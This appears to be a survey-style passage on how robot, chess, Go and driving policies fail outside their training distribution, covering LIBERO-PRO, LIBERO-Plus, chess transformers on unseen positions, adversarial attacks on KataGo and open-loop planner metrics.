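LIBERO appeared in 2023 as a test of lifelong learning, meaning how well a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next. Researchers now mostly use it as a general test for vision-language-action models. They train a model on demonstrations of the tasks and then run 50 rollouts of each. The 40 tasks are for a table-top arm and are divided into four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the arm picks up a bowl that the instruction identifies by its position, such as next to the cookie box. In the Object suite, it puts a named grocery item in a basket. The Goal suite has different goals in a single scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps.

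Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, explain why high scores on this test are easy to misread. They describe a task by its instruction $l$, its visual surroundings $W$, its objects $O$, the objects' starting positions $R_0$ and the condition for success $G$. For a training task and the test task that corresponds to it,

$$l'=l,\qquad W'=W,\qquad O'=O,\qquad G'=G,\qquad R_0'\approx R_0$$

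LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only in starting positions, by amounts too small to see. It therefore gives a useful estimate of the nominal failure rate, but a policy that finds the bottle will score nearly the same as one that reaches for where the bottle always stands.

### Reaching for a bottle that is not there

To distinguish these two kinds of policy, Zhou and colleagues changed the task "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

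Moving the bottle is a better test than removing it or giving a gibberish instruction, because those two changes, like the cat and dog pictures, leave the model with no correct movement to make. For OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. It is a larger model with more varied training data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of size and data.

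The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but they nearly always failed when the positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5 on the Goal suite with changed positions, where it succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other two models succeeded in none.

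Zhou and colleagues also combined two tasks in one instruction. A model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do both. They attribute this to a lack of compositional reasoning. A simpler cause may also contribute, because the arm has to start the second step wherever the first one left it, and the demonstrations of turning on the stove probably never started there.

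### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was a larger and more systematic test of ten models under seven kinds of change, applied one at a time. The table gives success rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more precise version of OpenVLA. Without changes, π0 succeeded in 94.2% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1%. The last column gives the average drop in success rate across all ten models, in percentage points.

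| Change | What the tester alters | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Position, distance or angle of the fixed camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 62 |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 6.6% | 37.2% | 60 |
| Image quality | Blur, fog or distortion | 79.4% | 76.7% | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 70.4% | 77.1% | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 79.6% | 85.8% | 30 |
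| Instruction | Wording | 61.0% | 81.5% | 25 |
| Background | Textures of walls, floor and table | 78.5% | 92.4% | 23 |

Changes to the camera and the starting pose hurt performance by far the most. Some moved the camera up to twice as far away or 15° to 75° around the scene, while others turned it by only 2° to 10°.

A wrist camera helps because its view does not depend on the fixed camera's position. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with a changed camera view, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's image, three of the models succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. When they blacked out both images, success rates were close to zero.

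The wrist camera does not explain everything, however. π0 takes several images as input but scored only 15.8% with a changed camera, while π0-FAST, a variant that encodes its actions differently, scored 66.4%. *ΔWAM* (2026), which presents a newer robot model, lists π0 twice, once with the LIBERO-Plus figures and once with a rerun that scored 61.0% with a changed camera and 40.8% with a changed starting pose. Both versions succeeded in over 90% of rollouts without changes. Two runs of nominally the same model can thus score similarly on standard LIBERO but differ nearly fourfold when the camera changes.

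Layout changes combine two different tests: adding unfamiliar objects to the scene and moving the target object. For five of the models, including π0, adding objects reduced performance only a little, but moving the target reduced it much more. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results and suggests that the models had learned where to reach in each scene.

The final LIBERO-Plus benchmark has 10,030 test tasks. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates and dropped those that all or most of several existing models could solve. This makes the benchmark slightly adversarial, because the models' failures helped determine which tasks were kept. The filter had little effect on π0's success rate, which fell from 15.8% to 13.8% with a changed camera and rose from 79.6% to 85.0% with changed lighting. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, LIBERO-Plus does not weight its changes by how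 often they occur in practice.

### Do the words matter?

Rewording the instruction lowered scores by an average of 25 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven, and OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model might understand language well enough to handle new wording, pick out a few keywords, or hardly use the instruction at all.

They argued against the keyword explanation because rewordings that removed the keywords, such as calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food", still did little damage to OpenVLA-OFT's performance. To test whether the model used the instruction at all, they left it blank. The model's success hardly changed on the Object suite, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite.

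In their last test, Fei and colleagues changed the instruction in scenes from the Object suite to name a different grocery item on the table, such as butter instead of alphabet soup. Success on the new task fell nearly to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm fetched the original item. The small drop in success after rewording therefore did not show that the models understood the instructions. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely.

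This conclusion is too strong because it relies heavily on the Object suite, where the scene alone identifies the task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so the model can identify the task only from the instruction. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 99.0% on the Object suite but only 53.2% on the Goal suite.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the question with four newer models in *Encoded but Not in Control*. Two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence reduced π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% on the Object suite and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. The other three models scored between 4% and 12% on the Goal suite, about what a policy would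 score by choosing one of the ten tasks at random.

They then repeated the test of asking for a different object, again with objects that were visible, within reach and in the training data. The table shows which object the arm went for.

| Setting | Model | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object suite | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| LIBERO Object suite | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
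| LIBERO Object suite | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LIBERO Object suite | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot, six scenes | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot, six scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

If asked for the barbecue sauce, one of these robots would usually fetch the tomato sauce, although its success rate on the original instructions is about 98%. The cause is probably the same as for the shortcuts that Xing and colleagues found, because the demonstrations for each scene in the Object suite have only one target.

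Jiang and colleagues also found that changing the instruction altered the actions computed at the models' intermediate layers, and that an unrelated sentence altered them more than an instruction naming a different object. A simple classifier could also identify the requested object from the internal representation of the instruction with nearly perfect accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the object's name is in the instruction, but it does rule out that the network discards the name early on.

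Their comparison of π0.5 before and after training on LIBERO is more informative. Before this training, the internal representations of instructions grouped by the object they named. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, though they still encoded the object's name. By an attention-based measure, the instruction contributed about a quarter of the input to π0.5's action generation on LIBERO and about a tenth on the real robot. They acknowledge that none of this proves what causes the wrong choice. A causal test would transplant the representation of one object's name into a run whose instruction names another object, and check whether the arm changes its target.

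### Two changes at once

In a real kitchen, the light, the camera and the objects' positions may all differ from the demonstrations at once. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes drawn from six kinds, with 2,000 trials per condition.

Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Imagine equal numbers of rollouts in the four conditions, and keep only the successes. Let $D_i=1$ if a success occurred under change $i$ and $0$ otherwise, and define $D_j$ in the same way. The measure is the covariance of the two:

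$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{s_{11}}{S}-\frac{s_{10}+s_{11}}{S}\cdot\frac{s_{01}+s_{11}}{S},\qquad S=s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11}$$

Multiplying out gives a simpler form:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}-s_{10}\,s_{01}}{S^2}$$

The measure is zero when each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present. It is negative when each change removes a larger fraction with the other present.

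The success rate was 97.1% without changes, 85.75% with a new background, and 57.3% with a new camera position. The rate was therefore 88% of its original value with the new background and 59% with the new camera position. If these fractions multiplied, the rate with both changes would be about 51%. The measured rate was 37.7%, which makes $\Delta$ about −0.016. The new background lowered the success rate by about 11 points on its own and by about 20 points when the camera had also moved.

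The same calculation gives a negative result for all 15 pairs, and 12 of them are statistically significant at the 5% level. The three exceptions all involve light. The experiment shows that multiplying the results of single-change tests would overestimate success. It covers one model and at most two changes at a time, so it does not show how quickly success falls when everything changes at once.

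### Scores in 2026

Later models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. The next table gives success rates on four of the seven kinds of change and the reported overall score. The PLaW-VLA row comes from *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and the others from *ΔWAM*. X-VLA is another vision-language-action model, and Cosmos Policy and ΔWAM are world-action models.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Image quality | Overall |
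|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, original figures | 13.8% | 6.0% | 68.9% | 79.0% | 53.6% |
| π0, rerun | 61.0% | 40.8% | 76.4% | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| X-VLA | 23.4% | 89.7% | 71.8% | 62.7% | 71.4% |
| PLaW-VLA | 41.5% | 73.5% | 89.9% | 55.2% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 75.8% | 63.3% | 82.2% | 92.7% | 82.2% |
| π0.5 | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

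ΔWAM has the highest reported overall score, but that score doesn't match its results on the seven kinds of change, which average 83.4%, or 82.8% when weighted by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks of each kind. The same weighting gives almost exactly the 85.7% reported for π0.5. Judged by its separate results, ΔWAM is probably behind π0.5 overall, although it is far ahead on changed starting poses.

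The overall score also doesn't show how unevenly the models perform across types of change. π0 almost always failed when the starting pose changed, but this is now a minor problem for X-VLA and ΔWAM. X-VLA still fails in about three quarters of rollouts with a changed camera, and ΔWAM in about four in ten with a changed layout. No model in the table exceeds 76% success with a changed camera. An engineer who expects the camera to move would rank these models quite differently from one who expects the arm's starting pose to vary.

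*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) evaluates its models on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus, 1,506 tasks with one rollout each. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.4 points for the full benchmark. Small differences in overall score are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Training on the changes in the test

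Some of the highest scores come from models trained on the same kinds of changes that the test contains. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), the PatchWAM model scored 80.2% on LIBERO-Plus when trained on the original LIBERO demonstrations and 91.8% when trained on data with LIBERO-Plus changes, including 97.9% on tests with a changed camera. The paper warns that the 91.8% score does not measure robustness to changes the model has not trained on, and notes that robustness to visual changes does not necessarily extend to new starting poses.

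Fei and colleagues had already found the same pattern when they retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The difference arose because they made the data by replaying the recorded actions in scenes with a new camera, new light or extra objects, and keeping the runs that still succeeded. Recorded actions no longer work if the arm starts somewhere else or the target moves, so the new training set contained neither change.

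The exact settings in training and testing were different. For example, the training camera angles differed by 5° from those in the test. The improvement therefore shows that the model can handle new camera angles after training on many others. This is a good solution for an engineer who knows that cameras will get knocked. The improvement is much weaker evidence that the model can handle a kind of change that nobody thought to include in training.

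Scores without such training are lower but still well above those of 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one model, a version of ABot-M0, on both benchmarks without retraining it in between. The model succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO rollouts and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus rollouts. The largest drop was on the Goal suite, from 97.6% to 75.4%. ΔWAM's paper says the model trained on "the official demonstrations". ΔWAM scored 60.9% with a changed camera, against 97.9% for PatchWAM, which suggests that the official demonstrations were the original ones.

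### Newer tests beyond LIBERO

Robustness on LIBERO-Plus does not reliably carry over to other tasks. *ΔWAM* also reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks. There, a changed starting pose reduced π0.5's success from 78.4% to 27.6%, although it had scored 77.5% with the same kind of change on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM's success fell from 92.2% without changes to 19.1% with a changed camera. Other benchmarks add further kinds of change. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), for instance, alters the hardware, including the position of the robot's base and the height of the table.

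The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes a benchmark that tries to prevent test conditions from leaking into training by taking all demonstrations from a simulated green-screen booth. The company tested four models in that booth and again with changes that depended on the task, such as new surroundings, objects or instructions. The best model, the company's own unreleased wall-oss-preview, succeeded in 53.9% of table-top rollouts in the familiar setting and 34.3% in the changed one. π0.5 fell from 26.1% to 16.1%.

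Changing the background sharply reduced mobile robots' success, whereas LIBERO-Plus gives the impression that backgrounds hardly matter. In three tasks, the robot had to drive to an object, pick it up and put it somewhere else. When only the surroundings and the table's appearance changed, wall-oss-preview's success rate fell from 58.3% to 5.0% and π0.5's from 29.2% to 0.8%. One likely reason is that every demonstration had the same green background, so the training data did not teach the models to ignore it. Pretraining on other robot data evidently did not make up for this.

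X2Real also has harder language tests than LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 succeeded in 75% of rollouts with a familiar kind of instruction, in 37.5% when the new instruction joined conditions with "and", and in none when it contained a negation. Wall-oss-preview's success rate fell from 87.5% to 2.5% with a negation. Unlike the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus, a negation changes which object is correct, so a model that relies mainly on the scene or the object names will fail.

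The same report also tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that received camera images and issued position commands for each gripper. On negated instructions, its score for partial progress was 48.5 points higher than wall-oss-preview's. Overall, it succeeded in 36.2% of rollouts in the changed settings, about the same as wall-oss-preview. It was better at tasks that mainly require reasoning and worse at those that mainly require dexterity. The comparison used only 10 rollouts per environment, and the simulation was paused while GPT-6 Astra made each decision, which took more than 30 seconds.

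*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) found that a general-purpose approach can also depend heavily on thinking time. Its model, trained in LIBERO, succeeded in 74.4% of standard LIBERO rollouts at high reasoning effort and 21.9% at low effort. Both rates are below those of the best imitation policies, even though the test tasks were familiar.

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured reasoning and execution separately. Each of its 35 simulated tasks depends on a physical fact that the robot has to work out. For example, a gripper cannot pick up a thin plate lying flat on a table, so the robot must first slide it to the edge. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, identified the relevant constraints in about 74% of cases and proposed a correct plan in about 70%. When it had to choose the movements and correct them as it went along, its average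 success rate was 11%, and it had any success on only three of the 16 tasks tried. Those 16 were a selection from the 35, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

Maurya and colleagues also report low success rates for Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and GR00T on these tasks, despite the policies' near-perfect scores on benchmarks such as LIBERO. The plate task shows why such tasks may be hard for imitation policies. A policy that has learned to reach for a plate and close the gripper will fail however accurately it locates the plate, because it needs to push the plate first.

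## A chess model trained by imitation on positions it never saw

A simple rule can determine whether a chess position lies outside the training distribution, which is hard to establish exactly for camera images. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed certain kinds of position from an imitation policy's training data and then tested the policy on them.

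### Training on filtered positions

The policy is a transformer with about 270 million parameters, trained on data from ChessBench, which Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. ChessBench has about 528 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, and it pairs each position with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated highest. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds on a typical position with 30 legal moves.

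The policy receives a line of text that gives the location of every piece, whose turn it is, the castling rights and the move count. It assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable one. Nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move. In a typical position, a random choice among the 1,968 would be legal only about 1.5% of the time.

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board turns into another piece, usually a queen. Only this lets a player have more queens, rooks, bishops or knights than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Mészáros and colleagues removed every board with either feature from the training data, about 2.5 million boards, or less than half a percent of the data. A board with three white queens then had a probability of exactly zero under the training distribution, so it is off-distribution even by the strictest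 definition.

A position can have zero probability in training and still resemble the training data. A board with an extra queen has only familiar pieces, and each moves as it always does. The filter also removed only boards, not moves, so the policy could still see a pawn one step from promotion and learn to promote it, though it never saw the resulting board if that board broke the rule.

### Legal moves and good moves

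Mészáros and colleagues tested whether the policy's next move was legal and whether it was good. They judged quality by whether the move was the first choice, or among the top ten, of a newer version of Stockfish that searches 20 moves deep. Each test set has about 1,000 positions.

| Test positions | Legal | Engine's first choice | Engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
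| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards of many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The policy follows the rules well on boards it cannot have seen. It made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, each time by trying to move a pinned piece, one that shields its own king from attack. Of these puzzles, 342 contained a pinned piece, so the error rate was about 1.2% on those and 0.4% overall.

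Matching the engine's first choice is a fair test only when one move is clearly best. Lichess selects its puzzles to meet that condition, and the newer Stockfish found the listed first move in 99.2% of the unfamiliar ones. The policy did almost as well on these as on familiar puzzles. In ordinary positions, several moves may be about equally good. On 100 of them, the newer Stockfish agreed with ChessBench's labels only 63% of the time, although an older version of Stockfish had produced the labels. The policy's 56.3% match rate therefore understates how well it chose moves.

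The problem is worst in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Only pawns and knights can move first, which leaves at most 20 legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues put the effective number at 12, because players rarely open by moving a pawn a single square. The first-choice score of 22.7% understates the model's ability, since many openings are reasonable. The top-ten score of 88.8% overstates it, since a random pick from those 12 moves would be in the top ten about 83% of the time if the engine's ten come from the same 12.

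The policy's choice of openings is more informative. It moved its c-pawn or d-pawn forward two squares in 72% of the starting positions, while Stockfish did so in 28%. The policy matched Stockfish's first choice in 22.7% of positions, not far above the 16% it would have matched by always advancing the d-pawn two squares. That advance is also legal in every Chess960 starting position, so a policy that replayed a memorised opening, much as He and colleagues' arm replayed recorded movements, would score 100% for legality. The boards of knights and rooks are therefore a better test of whether the policy learned the rules.

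The test boards have two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights against a nearly bare black king. By a rough count, White has about 65 legal moves on average, so a random legal move would match the engine's first choice about 1.5% of the time and be in its top ten about 15% of the time. The policy's rates were 2.0% and 13.8%. Its moves were usually legal, but they agreed with the engine about as often as random legal moves would. White is so far ahead, though, that many other moves probably win too.

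A better measure would be how much each move worsens the position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses centipawn loss, the drop in an engine's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, so choosing a different winning move adds little loss. It found that language models play decently in positions like those they probably saw in training and generalise poorly to other positions. The paper acknowledges that it could not fully separate unfamiliarity from tactical difficulty.

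### Whole games

Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 out of 20. The score in the next table counts a draw as half a win. Besides Chess960, they tested Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate, and Black wins by capturing every pawn. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde, so the opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants.

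| Game | Legal moves | Tournament score | Place among six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

Small differences in the rate of illegal moves add up over a game. If illegal moves occurred independently at these rates, the policy would play 40 legal moves in a row in 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games.

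Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so bad openings alone don't explain the drop in Chess960. After those moves, some positions could also have arisen in ordinary chess, so a whole game is a less exact off-distribution test than a single starting position.

The policy's Lichess ratings for the two games were almost equal, and Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays Chess960 almost as well as standard chess against the opponents there. They suggest that people also rely on memorised openings and patterns, and so lose strength in Chess960 as the policy does, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. This explanation fits an earlier result from Ruoss and colleagues, whose much smaller model, with 9 million parameters, had a Lichess rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

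But Lichess rates standard chess and Chess960 separately, so equal ratings do not mean equal skill. A rating of 1550 was better than 48.5% of players in standard chess, while 1571 was better than only 42.9% in Chess960. The opponents also differed. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess, where few were human, and 2041 in Chess960. The tournaments are better evidence because the policy faced the same five engines in both games. Its score was 25 points lower in Chess960.

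In Horde, the policy won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues interpret its better result with Black as a sign that the policy can adapt to a new goal, since it had learned that capturing pieces is useful. But the colour itself may explain much of the difference, since Black won 61% of the games when the engines played each other.

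### Advantages that a robot does not have

Chess gives an imitation policy unusually good demonstrations. Stockfish looked far ahead before choosing each move and could label hundreds of millions of positions, whereas Cowling's operator recorded 225 demonstrations. The positions came from people's games, which include many blunders, so the demonstrations include a strong player's moves from bad positions. A careful driver's recordings contain almost no such recoveries.

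The policy also sees the whole board without noise, and lacks only the history of the game. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, and without that history the policy cannot tell whether it is repeating a position. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess, against 5% in the tournament, where Stockfish could detect an upcoming repetition and avoid it.

Most of the tests score only one move from a position the tester set up, so they cannot reveal compounding error. The puzzles test slightly longer sequences, usually three or four moves, and the policy found the full solution in 58.8% of the familiar puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones.

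### A Go program that learned from its own games

Nobody chose the unfamiliar chess positions to defeat this particular policy, but researchers have deliberately searched for ways to defeat a much stronger player, the Go program KataGo. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than the best human players. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes a superhuman player, which beats people and strong programs, from a perfect player, which chooses an optimal move in every legal position.

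KataGo learned by playing against itself, without copying human experts. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses this output to look ahead. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search prefers. This resembles imitation, except that the expert is the program's own search and the training positions come from its own games. KataGo therefore avoids the mismatch that makes a driving model trained by imitation drift away from its training data.

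Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to exploit the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Each opponent played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but could not see the weights. It had no perturbation budget because it could only make legal moves.

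Their first opponent got KataGo to end the game early, when the scoring rules favoured the opponent. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and repeated the attack. The new opponent led KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it clearly superhuman. It still won 72% against the original KataGo, without the passing fix, when that version examined 10 million positions per move.

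Amateurs beat these opponents, which defeat KataGo only by steering the game into positions it misjudges. Self-play rarely produces such positions because neither copy of the program steers the game toward them. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs. Adversarial failure is therefore not limited to policies that copy an expert.

### Defending Go programs

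KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small share of its training games from rings and similar positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new opponents against each. The second defence alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board locally, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

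| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All three of these opponents used some form of ring. After the nine rounds, KataGo won almost every game against the attackers it had trained on. But a separately trained opponent, using less than 5% as much computation as the defence, beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. That opponent won only 4% at 4,096 positions per move, so the defence made attacks harder when KataGo searched more. Another opponent found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against one fixed attack is fairly easy, while defending against an attacker that can adapt is still unsolved.

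The network's design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Wang and colleagues' opponent played 720 games against each, starting from positions that already contained a ring, and succeeded in 70% of games against the first network and 24% against the second. Both networks had learned from a million games by strong human players, so the weakness also appears in Go policies trained by imitation. Ju and colleagues did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, and the results from Tseng and colleagues suggest that such an opponent could do considerably better than 24%.

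In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of these positions correctly because he has added many more examples by hand. He still considers the problem unsolved, because rules of thumb about which groups are safe work for ordinary shapes but fail for rings, and rings come in too many sizes and combinations for examples to cover them all. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

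KataGo has since released transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. The new networks could play better on average and still lose to an opponent trained to beat them, since KataGo was already superhuman when the first attacks succeeded. Testing this would require training new opponents against them.

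## Driving planners in simulation and on the road

Opponents beat KataGo by steering games into positions it misjudged. Other cars can similarly lead a driving planner, a program that decides where a car should go over the next few seconds, into situations it handles badly. Researchers now search in simulation for traffic that makes planners crash, but most published planner scores come from easier open-loop tests.

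### A planner with no cameras

Researchers often run open-loop tests on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, with images from cameras all around the car. The planner receives the images, the car's own motion and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a path for the next three seconds. The L2 error is the average distance in metres between that path and the one the human driver took. The collision rate is how often the planned path would hit another road user.

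A small network can do well on both measures without any view of the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), researchers at Baidu gave a network the car's past path, speed and similar data but no images. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then removed the past path, because a human driver had produced it and it might reveal part of the answer. The resulting network, Ego-MLP, receives only speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the car's heading) and the driving command.

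The table compares Ego-MLP with UniAD and VAD, two large networks that detect other road users, predict their movements and learn to plan by imitating recorded drives. The last column shows the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road, a measure that Li and colleagues added.

| Planner | Input | L2 error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | Motion, command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
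| VAD | Cameras, motion, command | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras, motion, command | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without motion data | Cameras, command | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without motion data | Cameras, command | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP matches the two large networks on L2 error and collisions, and both large networks do much worse without the motion data. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset, because 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right.

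Unlike the misleading brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example, speed is a cue that a planner needs, because a car at 15 metres per second will be about 45 metres further on in three seconds unless it brakes or accelerates. But since speed alone can predict position this well, a low L2 error is weak evidence that the planner is responding to anything on the road.

Codevilla and colleagues' stalled cars raised the question of how a false speed reading would affect a planner. Li and colleagues tested this on VAD in an open-loop test. Halving the speed reading raised VAD's L2 error from 0.37 to 3.19 metres. Blanking all the camera images raised it only to 0.46 metres, although VAD's object detection score fell to zero.

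They conclude that the blank images left planning largely unaffected. But the collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate of road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, which weakens that conclusion. The cameras probably matter in a minority of scenes that hardly affect the average L2 error.

Turns are one such minority. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to also recognise the road map, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% when going straight. Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the overall collision rate rose.

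Improving one open-loop score can also worsen another. UniAD's extra step, which bends the planned path away from other road users, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The road-edge measure is also flawed, because a car that plans to stay still never crosses the edge. VAD scored well on it when Li and colleagues set the speed reading to zero.

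### Predicting the closed-loop score

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a study from Bosch, compared planners' open-loop scores with their results on Bench2Drive. This closed-loop benchmark has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where other cars react to the planner's car. Its driving score is

$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

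where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one offence. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that does both and still finishes the route scores 42 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues collected published results rather than running planners themselves, and had both an L2 error and a driving score for seven planners. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, far from the −1 of a perfect predictor, but the seven rows they print give about −0.14. Neither value differs reliably from zero with so few planners. UniAD had the lowest error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

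They found a much closer match for NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark. NAVSIM plays the planned path forward for four seconds while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and scores the outcome:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable road. The other terms reward comfort, progress along the route and a safe time to collision. A safe, comfortable path with a progress score of 0.8 gets about 0.92, but a serious collision would reduce that to zero.

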